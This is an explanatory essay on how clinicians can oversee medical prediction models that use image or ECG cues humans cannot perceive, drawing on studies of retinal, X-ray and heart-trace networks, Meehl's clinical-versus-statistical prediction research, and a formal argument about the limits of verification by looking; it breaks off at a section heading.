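# How humans should oversee predictors that detect cues humans cannot perceive

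## Predictors that use cues people cannot see

A *predictor* is any model that turns the record of a case, such as a medical image or recording, into a risk score or a class. Some predictors use *hidden cues*, which are features of the record that help the predictor but that trained people do not perceive when they look. Most known examples come from medicine in the past decade, after researchers began training deep neural networks (programs with millions of adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs match known answers) directly on image pixels and recorded voltages. When such a predictor feeds into a decision, a person, called the *overseer*, usually has the authority to accept, change or reject its recommendation.

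A cardiologist may read a patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's voltage, as normal, while a predictor uses the same recording to estimate a high risk of death within a year. Someone then has to decide whether to call the patient back, order more tests or do nothing. If a junior colleague had flagged the recording, the cardiologist would look at it again, but here a second look will probably give the same answer as the first. The normal reading is also weak evidence against the flag if the predictor works from something cardiologists do not see. The predictor could still be wrong, and even a good one will flag many people who go on to live for years.

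### Measuring a predictor on 1,000 cases

The number depends on a few standard measures. Suppose a predictor uses heart traces from 1,000 patients to sort them into three groups by their risk of dying within a year. The numbers are invented.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Died within a year | Survived the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 594 |
| 8% | 300 | 24 | 276 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
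| All | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

The hospital has to choose a *decision threshold*, the predicted risk above which it acts. At a threshold of 20%, it follows up the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30%. *Sensitivity* is the share of those who die whom the predictor flags, here 30 of 60, or 50%. *Specificity* is the share of survivors whom it leaves unflagged, 870 of 940, or 93%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who die, 30 of 100, or 30%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 5%, sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity falls to 63% and positive predictive value to 13.5%, because staff follow up 400 patients, of whom 54 die. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a missed death is compared with a needless test, which the table does not show.

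The *AUC* (area under the curve of sensitivity against false alarm rate) is the chance that a random patient who died has a higher score than a random patient who survived, counting ties as half. It does not depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and the predictor in the table scores 0.82. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The predictor in the table is perfectly calibrated, so 8% of the patients scored at 8% died. Doubling every predicted risk would leave the AUC at 0.82, because the order of the patients would not change, but a doctor who took a prediction of 60% at face value would be badly misled, since the true risk would be 30%.

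Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. In a clinic where only 1% of patients die within the year, the same sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 93% would mean that about 7% of flagged patients die, instead of 30%. A single flagged patient who survives the year is therefore almost no evidence against the predictor, and the overseer needs many cases to judge it.

### Three documented cases

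The best-known early case concerns the retina. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients, then tested them on 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and 999 patients from an American eye-screening service. In both groups, the network distinguished men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97. Medical training does not teach ophthalmologists any such difference, but the paper reports no test of whether they can see one. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each with one male and one female eye, and asked them to pick the male eye. The ophthalmologists chose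 correctly 51.6% of the time, no better than chance or than 31 people who had never worked with such images.

Later groups have repeated the result, usually with lower figures. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93, though accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% at an outside hospital. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed clinical population. The amount of training data seems to matter a good deal. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), networks trained on a few thousand images scored between 0.60 and 0.75. The features that the best networks use are still unclear, and in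 March 2026 *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* described them as elusive.

Race in X-rays is a more troubling example, because doctors had assumed the information was not there. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them at hospitals that had supplied no training data. For chest X-rays, the AUC in those tests was between 0.91 and 0.98. The researchers then checked whether other variables could explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65. Cutting the image down to one ninth of its area barely reduced performance. Networks could also still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the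 team could not tell they were X-rays. The evidence that humans cannot do the task is weaker, because the study did not test human readers and relied on a widely held belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible.

Later studies suggest a partial explanation for the finding. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound across hospitals, while race prediction carried over poorly and seemed to depend on known confounders. In heart MRI, according to *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), the racial signal lay mostly outside the heart, in fat under the skin and in image artefacts. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological factors such as how staff took the image. That is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which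 race prediction held up when the training images came from a single hospital and a single type of equipment. If the later account is right, the cue may often be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label for a reason that will not hold, or should not count, in use. A diagnostic predictor also does not necessarily learn every cue that a network can learn. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) found that networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs, so they had learned the racial shortcut only slightly, if at all.

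*Prediction of mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues, 2020) reports the case closest to the cardiologist's problem. The researchers trained a network on 1,169,662 heart traces from 253,397 patients to predict death from any cause within a year. On 168,914 other patients, of whom 14,207 died, the network's AUC was 0.88. Among the 45,285 patients whose traces a physician had read as normal, it was still 0.85.

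The preprint *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019) also reports a test of whether cardiologists could see the difference. Three cardiologists, blind to the outcomes, looked at 401 pairs of normal traces and tried to pick the patient who died. They picked correctly 55% to 68% of the time. After studying 240 further pairs with the answers attached, they scored between 50% and 75%. On 401 pairs, a person guessing at random would rarely score above 55%, so at least one of the three was seeing something. The cardiologists mostly could not see the cue, though some saw more of it than others.

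It is also unclear how much of that 0.85 comes from information that a doctor couldn't find in the patient's chart. A network can estimate age from a heart trace, and older people die more often. But the trace seems to contain information about risk beyond the patient's age. Pinto-Filho, Gomes and colleagues, in *Deep neural network estimated electrocardiographic age*, found that patients whose traces looked more than eight years older than their actual age had a death rate about 1.8 times as high. Other groups have since built similar mortality predictors, including Salimi, Nademi and colleagues, who used 1.6 million traces from Alberta. Researchers have also applied the method to sudden cardiac death.

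### Three ways a cue can be hidden

"Hidden" covers at least three situations, and they differ in what an overseer could learn to check.

A cue can be too faint for the senses. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, had ten radiologists read 720 breast-screening exams, with differing amounts of fine detail blurred away, and ran networks on the same exams. For soft-tissue lesions the blurring made no difference to the radiologists, while the networks got worse. Much of the detail that the networks relied on lay outside the regions the radiologists had marked as most suspicious. (Networks trained on blurred images coped with the blur, so the ordinary ones were using the fine detail without strictly needing it.)

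Practice at looking will not help people much with a cue like this, but image processing might. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* describes an experiment in which radiologists gave their overall impression of mammograms taken years before any cancer was visible. Removing the coarsest components of the images improved the radiologists' ability to tell which women would develop cancer by about 0.65 on d′, a scale measured in standard deviations. With the right filter or a second instrument, an overseer may be able to see such a cue.

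Other cues are visible, but nobody has thought to look for them. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides and then grouped the image patches associated with high risk. One group that stood out showed small clusters of tumour cells lying against fat. People could learn to recognise this feature with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy, and the amount of it on a slide predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole network (AUC of 0.66 and 0.68 in two test sets, against 0.70 and 0.69). Pathologists had themselves described a largely overlapping sign. According to a July 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, trained specialists can assess that sign on routine slides with no extra staining.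 This is the best situation for an overseer, because a pathologist who doubts a high score can go back to the slide and look for tumour cells against fat.

The most awkward possibility is a cue made up of many weak signs that no one can add up by eye. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari et al., 2023), an earlier version of the retina study, confirmed five differences between male and female eyes, such as a darker area around the optic disc and more branches in the vessels. The male and female averages were only 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations apart on each sign. If signs are independent and roughly bell-shaped, their differences *d* combine as *D* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …), and the AUC of the best weighted sum is Φ(*D*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The five signs together then give an AUC of about 0.65, and probably less in practice, since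 four of them describe the same vessels. Reaching an AUC of 0.97 would take more than a hundred independent signs of this size.

Perhaps the best networks use a hundred signs, or perhaps they use a few strong ones that nobody has found. Measuring more features helps only to a point. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 from a regression on known clinical measurements. Still, people can learn more than we would expect from the arithmetic. Delavari and colleagues taught their ophthalmologists the new signs in about 15 minutes, and the ophthalmologists' scores rose sharply. They averaged 74% in the practice trials, which gave feedback. That is close to the best result from the researchers' own network (an AUC of 0.73, after training on only about 3,300 images) but far below 0.97.

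When a predictor adds up weak signs, an overseer could in principle confirm every measurement and still be unable to tell by eye whether the total is right. To check the total, the overseer has to compare many predictions with what later happened.

Real predictors mix these types of cue. In the colorectal study, ten describable features accounted for around 60% of the variation in the network's scores, and 200 accounted for 73% to 80%. For the heart traces, the mix is still unclear. A model restricted to 39 routine measurements did worse than one given the raw voltages, which suggests that some of the cues lie outside the standard reading. But *ECG-surv*, a 2024 follow-up in two Taiwanese patient groups, found that high-risk patients tended to have a flatter P wave, the small bump that marks the contraction of the upper chambers, and a cardiologist can look for that. An overseer will usually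 not know at first which types of cue a new predictor uses.

### Better accuracy and better perception

A predictor can detect cues that experts cannot see without being more accurate than they are, and vice versa. Chess programs beat every human player although both sides can see the whole board. In cardiology, the 2019 preprint mentions a network that classified heart rhythms better than cardiologists, who diagnose rhythms from features they can see. Programs like these are more accurate because they weigh visible evidence better. An overseer can at least look at the same evidence and may sometimes catch a mistake.

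A predictor can also use cues people cannot see and still do no better than one that uses ordinary facts. When Poplin and colleagues used retinal photographs to predict heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years, the AUC was 0.70. A standard European risk calculator, which uses facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure, scored 0.72 on the same people. The test group had only 150 events, too few to distinguish the two scores, but there was no sign that the photographs did better. Even the AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex from the photographs is worse than someone could achieve by reading the patient's file.

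Showing that a cue is hidden from people therefore shows that examining the record more closely is a poor way to check the predictor, but it gives the overseer no reason to defer to it. Whether to follow the predictor in a disagreement depends on how often it is right compared with a person who has the whole chart and the patient in the room.

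## What research on clinical and statistical prediction found

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before anyone trained a network on medical images. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the existing comparisons, about 20, in a book called *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked only which is right more often, a person or a formula, when both have the same data about a case and must predict which of a few possible things will happen.

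The question is only how to combine data that have already been collected. In *mechanical combination*, a fixed rule or equation turns the data into a prediction, so the same data always give the same answer. In clinical combination, an expert or a case conference reaches a prediction by informal judgment. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, complain that people keep confusing the kind of data with the way of combining them. The two are distinct, since an equation can include an interviewer's impression as a rating, and a psychologist can combine test scores by intuition.

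They describe a 1941 study by Wittman that shows the difference well. Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, including whether the patient's character was more anal or more oral. Adding up the items put about 81% of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome groups. The psychiatric staff, who discussed the patients at a conference before treatment, put about 45% in the right group. The staff also judged how the treatment had turned out, which should if anything have made their predictions look more accurate. So the psychiatrists' impressions contained a good deal of information, and the staff lost much of it when they combined them.

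For a fair comparison, Meehl wanted the person and the formula to have exactly the same data. Researchers also had to check that the formula had not merely fitted chance patterns in one sample, usually by testing it on new cases. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that researchers have often broken the equal-data rule, generally by giving the person more. In 1943, for instance, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus further test scores, an eight-page form about such things as hobbies and books in the home, and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades worse.

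### The meta-analyses

The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies on health and human behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians' predictions were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

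Grove and Meehl report that in one of these analyses, the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinician was clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. They treated a difference as clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more information than the clinicians. The clinicians' training and experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula. They did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview.

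In half of the studies, the formula and the clinicians predicted about equally well. Grove and Meehl count these ties in the formula's favour because a formula costs less to use. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost the taxpayer at least 12 times as much as a clerk with a formula. This cost argument does not apply to a hospital that pays for both a predictor and a person to oversee it.

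A 2006 meta-analysis of predictions by mental health practitioners, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, had similar results. In its strictest set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of those comparisons, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were about even in 38%.

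*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers hiring and university admissions, with 25 samples from 17 studies. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means the prediction is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
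| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or university grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had additional information about the applicants. The formula still had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students, whose outcomes faculty members predicted better. Some of these correlations overstate the formula's accuracy, because researchers had fitted the weights to the same people they then predicted. The strictest correction for this removed the formula's advantage for two of the five outcomes but didn't reverse it for any.

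### Where clinicians did as well or better

Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but found none. Clinicians came out ahead in eight of the 136 studies, and those eight had no subject or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance, since a few studies out of 136 will give misleading results, and to the clinicians having had more data.

Dawes and colleagues say much the same about the exceptions they knew of in medicine. In a 1989 study of intensive care, a specialist doctor predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiology and chronic illness. The doctor had taken a history, examined the patient and looked at the X-rays and laboratory results. The doctor may have noticed something at the bedside that APACHE-II did not include, and a formula that included it might have done as well. A later version, APACHE-III,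 predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors' judgement did.

This reasoning is sound if the aim is to find out who combines data better, because a clinician who wins with additional data has not shown any skill at combining. But a hospital deciding whether to let the doctor overrule the score needs to consider what the doctor learned at the bedside. This is *private information*, facts about the case that the predictor's input does not contain, and it is most of the reason for having a doctor there. The studies that Dawes and colleagues set aside as unfair are therefore probably closer to real oversight than the fair ones.

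In medical diagnosis, too, statistical rules look less clearly better than doctors than the big meta-analyses suggest. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies of conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis, with 46 comparisons between a rule and a doctor. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the doctor missed a similar share of diagnoses among the patients they cleared, and the rule cleared more patients in 9 of these. In 8 other comparisons the rule missed more diagnoses, and it made up for this with fewer false alarms in only two. The rule never both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients.

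Much of the difference between doctors and rules seems to come from the choice of threshold. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung, doctors cleared 67% of them, and 3.0% of those they cleared had a clot. A rule designed for caution cleared only 24%, of whom 1.3% had a clot. It is hard to tell from these figures which judged better, because the doctors and the rule balanced missed clots against needless tests differently. In another study, of 7,940 patients, doctors and a different rule cleared almost the same share of patients, and almost the same share of those cleared had a clot.

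Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of these 31 studies at high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. In most comparisons, the doctors had collected data in a structured way before judging, which may have made their judgments better than usual. The review excluded rules for interpreting tests such as electrocardiograms, so it does not directly apply to the heart-trace predictor. Still, I would not expect a doctor who has examined a patient to lose to a short checklist by the margins found in hiring.

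Some of the results that favour formulas are also weaker than they look. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, interviewers rated prisoners who were up for parole, and the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. The interviewers' ratings hardly predicted which ones (the highest correlation was 0.06), while three facts from the file gave a correlation of 0.22. But nobody could observe how the prisoners who were kept in prison would have behaved if released. If the interviewers had kept the most dangerous people in prison, their ratings would look less accurate among those released than they were for the whole group. Dawes and colleagues concede this possibility, but object that defenders of clinical judgement need a new excuse of this kind for every study and rarely bring data to support it. That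 is a fairly convincing reply about the literature as a whole, but it doesn't solve the problem with the parole study.

### Why a simple sum beats a careful judge

A formula's main advantage is that it treats every case the same way. In an invented example, a doctor must choose two of four patients for follow-up. Each patient has two warning signs, scored from 0 to 10, and a point on either sign adds the same amount to the risk. On average across patients, the doctor correctly gives the signs equal weight. With any one patient, though, the doctor pays more attention to one sign, counting it at 1.5 times its score and the other at half.

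| Patient | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Simple sum | Sign the doctor stresses | Doctor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 11.5 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 8.5 |

The simple sum picks B and D, who have the highest risk, while the doctor wrongly picks A and C. The doctor looked at the right signs, read them correctly, had no bias towards either sign, and could give a sensible reason for each choice, such as the striking first sign in patient A.

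Psychologists measure this with the *lens model*, which treats a judge as someone looking at the outcome through a set of cues. It splits the correlation *r* between a judge's predictions and the outcomes into parts:

*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues. *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that best fits them. *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is high if the judge's usual weights are about right. *C* measures whether the judge knows something the sums leave out. It is above zero if the judge's departures from the usual weights go in the same direction as the errors of the best weighted sum.

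Kuncel and colleagues report that *C* is typically zero or very small. When it is zero, the second half of the equation disappears, and since *G* and *R*ₛ cannot exceed 1, the judge's correlation with the outcome cannot exceed *R*ₑ. If the two warning signs are independent and equally variable, and together account for half of the variation in outcomes, their simple sum has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome. If the doctor's emphasis shifts at random as the table shows, *G* is 1 and *R*ₛ is 0.89, so the doctor's correlation is 0.63. Kuncel and colleagues found a larger gap for job performance, with correlations of 0.28 for the experts and 0.44 for the formula. If the experts had no useful knowledge beyond the formula's cues, *G* times *R*ₛ would have to be about 0.64.

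This also explains why studies in the same literature found that a formula fitted to an expert's own past predictions usually predicts better than the expert. The formula uses the expert's average weights and leaves out how those weights vary from case to case. If it were fitted to enough of the doctor's scores, it would give the two signs equal weight and pick B and D.

When cues tend to point the same way, almost any set of weights on them with the right signs gives similar rankings. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted parole outcomes in Illinois by counting how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour, without weighting them. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists did no better overall and left many cases undecided.

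Experts also get little feedback that would help them improve. Dawes and colleagues point out that few psychologists check what happened to their clients years later. Those who try must rely on memories already influenced by knowing the outcome. An analyst, however, can refit a formula whenever new outcomes arrive.

The example closest to image reading is a 1972 study by Einhorn of patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal. Pathologists rated nine features they thought important in biopsy slides and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A statistical combination of the same nine ratings did modestly predict survival, so the pathologists could see useful features but could not turn them into a prognosis.

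### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to following a formula. In his example, a sociologist has an equation that gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday night, then learns that Professor X has a broken leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the equation. A *broken-leg cue* is a rare, decisive fact like this that the formula lacks. Each such fact may be too unusual to build into the equation, but there are many of them, and together they may affect a fair number of cases.

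Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to assess how often clinicians are right when they disagree with a formula. Suppose a doctor and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction for 1,000 patients and disagree on 200. They are right equally often on the other 800, and exactly one of them is right on each of the 200. If the doctor is right on more than 100 of the 200, the doctor does better overall. Studies show that clinicians do not do better overall, so their departures from the formula must be wrong at least as often as they are right. People remember the times when they would have corrected the formula's mistake and forget the times when they would have changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

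They also explain why the analogy misleads. Everyone can see a cast and knows how it affects a person's plans for the evening, but a parole officer who believes a prisoner has changed may be wrong both about the change and about what follows from it.

Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in the argument. Most disagreements may come from inconsistent weighting rather than broken legs. Suppose the doctor is right in 90 of the 200 disagreements, and so finishes 20 patients behind the formula. Perhaps 20 of the disagreements involve real broken legs, and the doctor gets 18 of those right. The other 180 come from inconsistent weighting, and the doctor gets 72 of them right. A doctor who followed the formula except for the 20 broken legs would beat it by 16 patients. A doctor who stopped acting on broken legs but still weighed everything else by feel would finish 36 behind instead of 20.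 Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that clinicians generally follow the formula and set a high bar for departing from it. They knew of no study that had tested this.

The arithmetic also treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed death is as bad as 20 needless follow-ups, a patient whom the predictor has cleared is worth calling back if the chance of death exceeds 1 in 21. An *override*, a decision that departs from the predictor's recommendation, can then be sensible even though it will usually prove unnecessary.

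In most of these studies, the clinician never saw the formula's answer. Dawes and colleagues cite a few in which people saw it and could depart from it, and those people did worse than the formula alone. In one, psychologists were given a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis using personality test results, and their diagnoses were still less accurate than the rule. In a similar study in 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen told people, correctly, that of two candidates for baseball's Most Valuable Player award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less. Both groups would have scored higher if they had always followed the rule.

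Dawes ran a riskier test at the University of Oregon. An earlier study had found that a simple formula could screen out 55% of the applicants whom the psychology department's admissions committee went on to reject, without screening out anyone the committee accepted. Dawes told the committee that it would see only applicants who had passed such a screen, but he secretly included some who had failed it and seemed to have a special strength. The committee didn't notice, and it rated none of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. It could always find applicants with similar strengths who had passed the screen. This shows that the committee agreed with the formula, but not that the formula was right, because nobody learned how the rejected applicants would have done.

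That is not much evidence on overrides, as Dawes and colleagues admit, and an award for baseball players is very different from hospital care. I think it is a reason to be suspicious of frequent overrides, but it offers very little guidance on how often a good overseer should make them.

### What follows from scoring on averages

Recht argues that formulas outperform clinical judgment almost by definition under the conditions Meehl set for comparing them. Meehl considered problems with few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and he judged each method by its average score over many cases. Under these conditions, if the future also resembles the past, the best possible prediction is statistical.

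The proof is short. Put everyone with identical data into one group. A method has to give them all the same prediction *p*, since nothing in the data tells them apart. Say that a share *q* of the group has the outcome. One common score, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the prediction and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The group's average is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

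and this is lowest when *p* equals *q*, the group's own rate. Other scoring rules can favour a different *p*, but the best choice still depends only on *q* and the rule. Recht's name for this is *metrical determinism*, meaning that the way we score predictions already fixes which method is best.

If 30 of 100 patients with identical data will die within the year, predicting 30% for all of them gives a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A doctor with no other information who predicts 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half scores 0.25.

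The proof covers the best possible formula, and a real formula can be much worse. Its makers may have had too few cases or data with many gaps, or the population may have changed since. Recht notes that medical risk scores sometimes go unrevised for decades, although they become outdated within years.

Many people object to statistical prediction because it judges them by what happened to others. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or won't. Grove and Meehl reply that a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette only once would still care a great deal whether the revolver had one bullet in its six chambers or five. Their reply seems right to me, because someone who has to act without knowing the outcome needs the odds, and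 past cases are the main source of those odds.

Recht's account allows a different objection. A doctor or judge may consider benefits that no score includes, and the person concerned cares more about their own case than about the average. Someone who objects on these grounds rejects the scoring rule, so further studies of accuracy cannot answer the objection. But the objection also does not show that the doctor or judge predicts better.

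An overseer should separate their own forecasts from other reasons for acting. A hospital can count how often forecasts such as "I think this patient will live" come true. But "this patient would rather not know" is a reason to act differently even if the forecast is correct.

### An overseer who sees only some of the inputs

Meehl's clinicians could see all the information that went into the formula, and had often supplied it themselves. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) illustrates the usual design with heart traces. Researchers ask experts which features of a trace they look at, then fit a statistical model to those features. The network that predicts death from heart traces learned from raw voltages instead.

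Dawes and colleagues sorted the comparisons by who had which data. The person and the formula can have the same data, one can have everything the other has and more, each can have something the other lacks, or they can have no data in common. In nearly all the studies, both had the same data or the person had more. None gave the formula everything the person had and more, and neither did any of Grove and Meehl's 136 studies. A hidden cue gives the formula this advantage even when both work from the same file, because the cardiologist has the voltages on the screen but cannot perceive part of what they contain. If the cardiologist also knows the patient, each side has something the other lacks. Dawes and colleagues regarded that arrangement as particularly hard to interpret and could name only one apparent example, a 1988 study of chest pain.

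In the older studies, people who could see all of a formula's inputs rarely combined them better than the formula did. People who can see only some of the inputs should do even worse, provided they have no information beyond the record. A cardiologist who overrules a well-tested network because the trace looks normal is relying on part of the evidence the network used, and probably weighing it less consistently. This inference from similar cases is very likely right, but nobody in this literature tested it directly.

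The findings are much less useful for an overseer with private information. In a variation on the earlier example, the doctor has examined the 100 patients with identical data. The doctor again predicts 10% for half and 50% for the other half, but this time the examination has separated the patients by risk, and 5 of the first 50 die and 25 of the second. The doctor's score is now 0.17, which beats the formula's 0.21. The predictions are the same as before, and only outcomes can show whether they reflect knowledge. Recht's proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that both sides have the same data.

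Private information may also matter more for these predictors than for the formulas Meehl studied. Those older formulas often included the facts that clinicians thought most important, such as previous convictions or school grades. A network that reads a single heart trace has no access to the patient's biopsy result or to yesterday's conversation about stopping treatment. With such narrow input, a predictor could quite often miss a decisive fact that the clinician knows, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

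They are also harder to recognise. The sociologist could read the equation, see that it had no term for broken legs, and confidently correct for the cast. A cardiologist who knows that a patient has a weak heart cannot check whether the network has already detected this from the voltages. Raising the predicted risk might therefore count the weak heart twice, while leaving the prediction unchanged might ignore an important fact.

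## What can be verified about a cue no one can see

A cardiologist cannot catch a network's mistakes by looking harder at the heart trace if the cue is completely hidden, and the proof takes one line. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops the argument in the context of testing AI systems, but its first steps apply to any observer.

Two inputs that an observer might see belong to the same *cell* if the observer cannot tell them apart, and these cells make up the observer's *partition* of the inputs. One partition *refines* another if each of its cells lies inside a single cell of the other, which means the first observer can make every distinction the second can. The *join* of two partitions describes what the two observers can distinguish together, so two inputs share a cell of the join only if neither observer can tell them apart.

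Let *P*(*s*) be what the observer perceives when shown input *s*. A verdict reached by looking depends on *s* only through *P*(*s*), so we can write it as *g*(*P*(*s*)). If inputs *s* and *t* look the same to the observer, then *P*(*s*) = *P*(*t*), so *g*(*P*(*s*)) = *g*(*P*(*t*)) and both inputs get the same verdict, however skilled the observer is at judging what they perceive.

Here are four invented traces.

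| Trace | What the cardiologist sees | Predicted risk of death within a year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irregular rhythm | 30% | Died |
| 2 | Signs of an old heart attack | 30% | Survived |
| 3 | Normal | 1% | Survived |
| 4 | Normal | 30% | Died |

The cardiologist can tell all four traces apart except 3 and 4. The predictor's scores separate trace 3 from the other three but do not distinguish those three from one another. Each separates some traces that the other does not, which Mahran expects is usually the case for observers built differently. Combining their distinctions separates all four traces.

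A cardiologist who predicts from the traces alone who will die must give the same answer for traces 3 and 4, and that answer will be right for exactly one of them. The cardiologist's confidence doesn't indicate which one, because it also depends on how the trace looks and so is the same for both.

The cardiologist can treat the two patients differently only by following the scores, so agreeing with the scores doesn't verify them. If a software fault swapped the two scores, the cardiologist would still see one normal trace marked 1% and another marked 30%, and would call back the wrong patient.

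### Noise and learning

The proof assumes that perception is exact and fixed. Suppose a cardiologist notices a difference in wave height only when it exceeds 0.15 mm, and three traces have waves of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 mm. The second trace looks the same as each of the others, but the first and third look different. No partition can describe this, because the first two traces would share a cell and so would the last two, which would put all three together. The cardiologist can also tell the first two apart by comparing each with the third, since only the first looks different from it. Mahran's theory treats a side-by-side view as a new input, so the proof still holds, but whether two traces "look the same" now depends on what else is on the screen.

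People can also faintly perceive a difference without being able to point to it. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed mammograms to 23 readers for half a second each. Forty of the images came from women who had no visible sign of cancer but later developed it, and 40 from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The median reader's AUC was about 0.555, where 0.5 is chance, and 20 of the 23 scored above 0.5. This ability is too weak to check a predictor on one patient, but a strict partition would ignore it and put many of these images in the same cell.

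Learning is a bigger gap in the theory, which treats an observer who has learned something as a new observer. The limit applied to the ophthalmologists both before and after their short lesson on telling male eyes from female ones, but no one could have predicted from the proof how much the lesson would help. If a test shows that experts cannot see a cue, the result applies only to those experts with the training they had at the time.

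### Bringing in another channel

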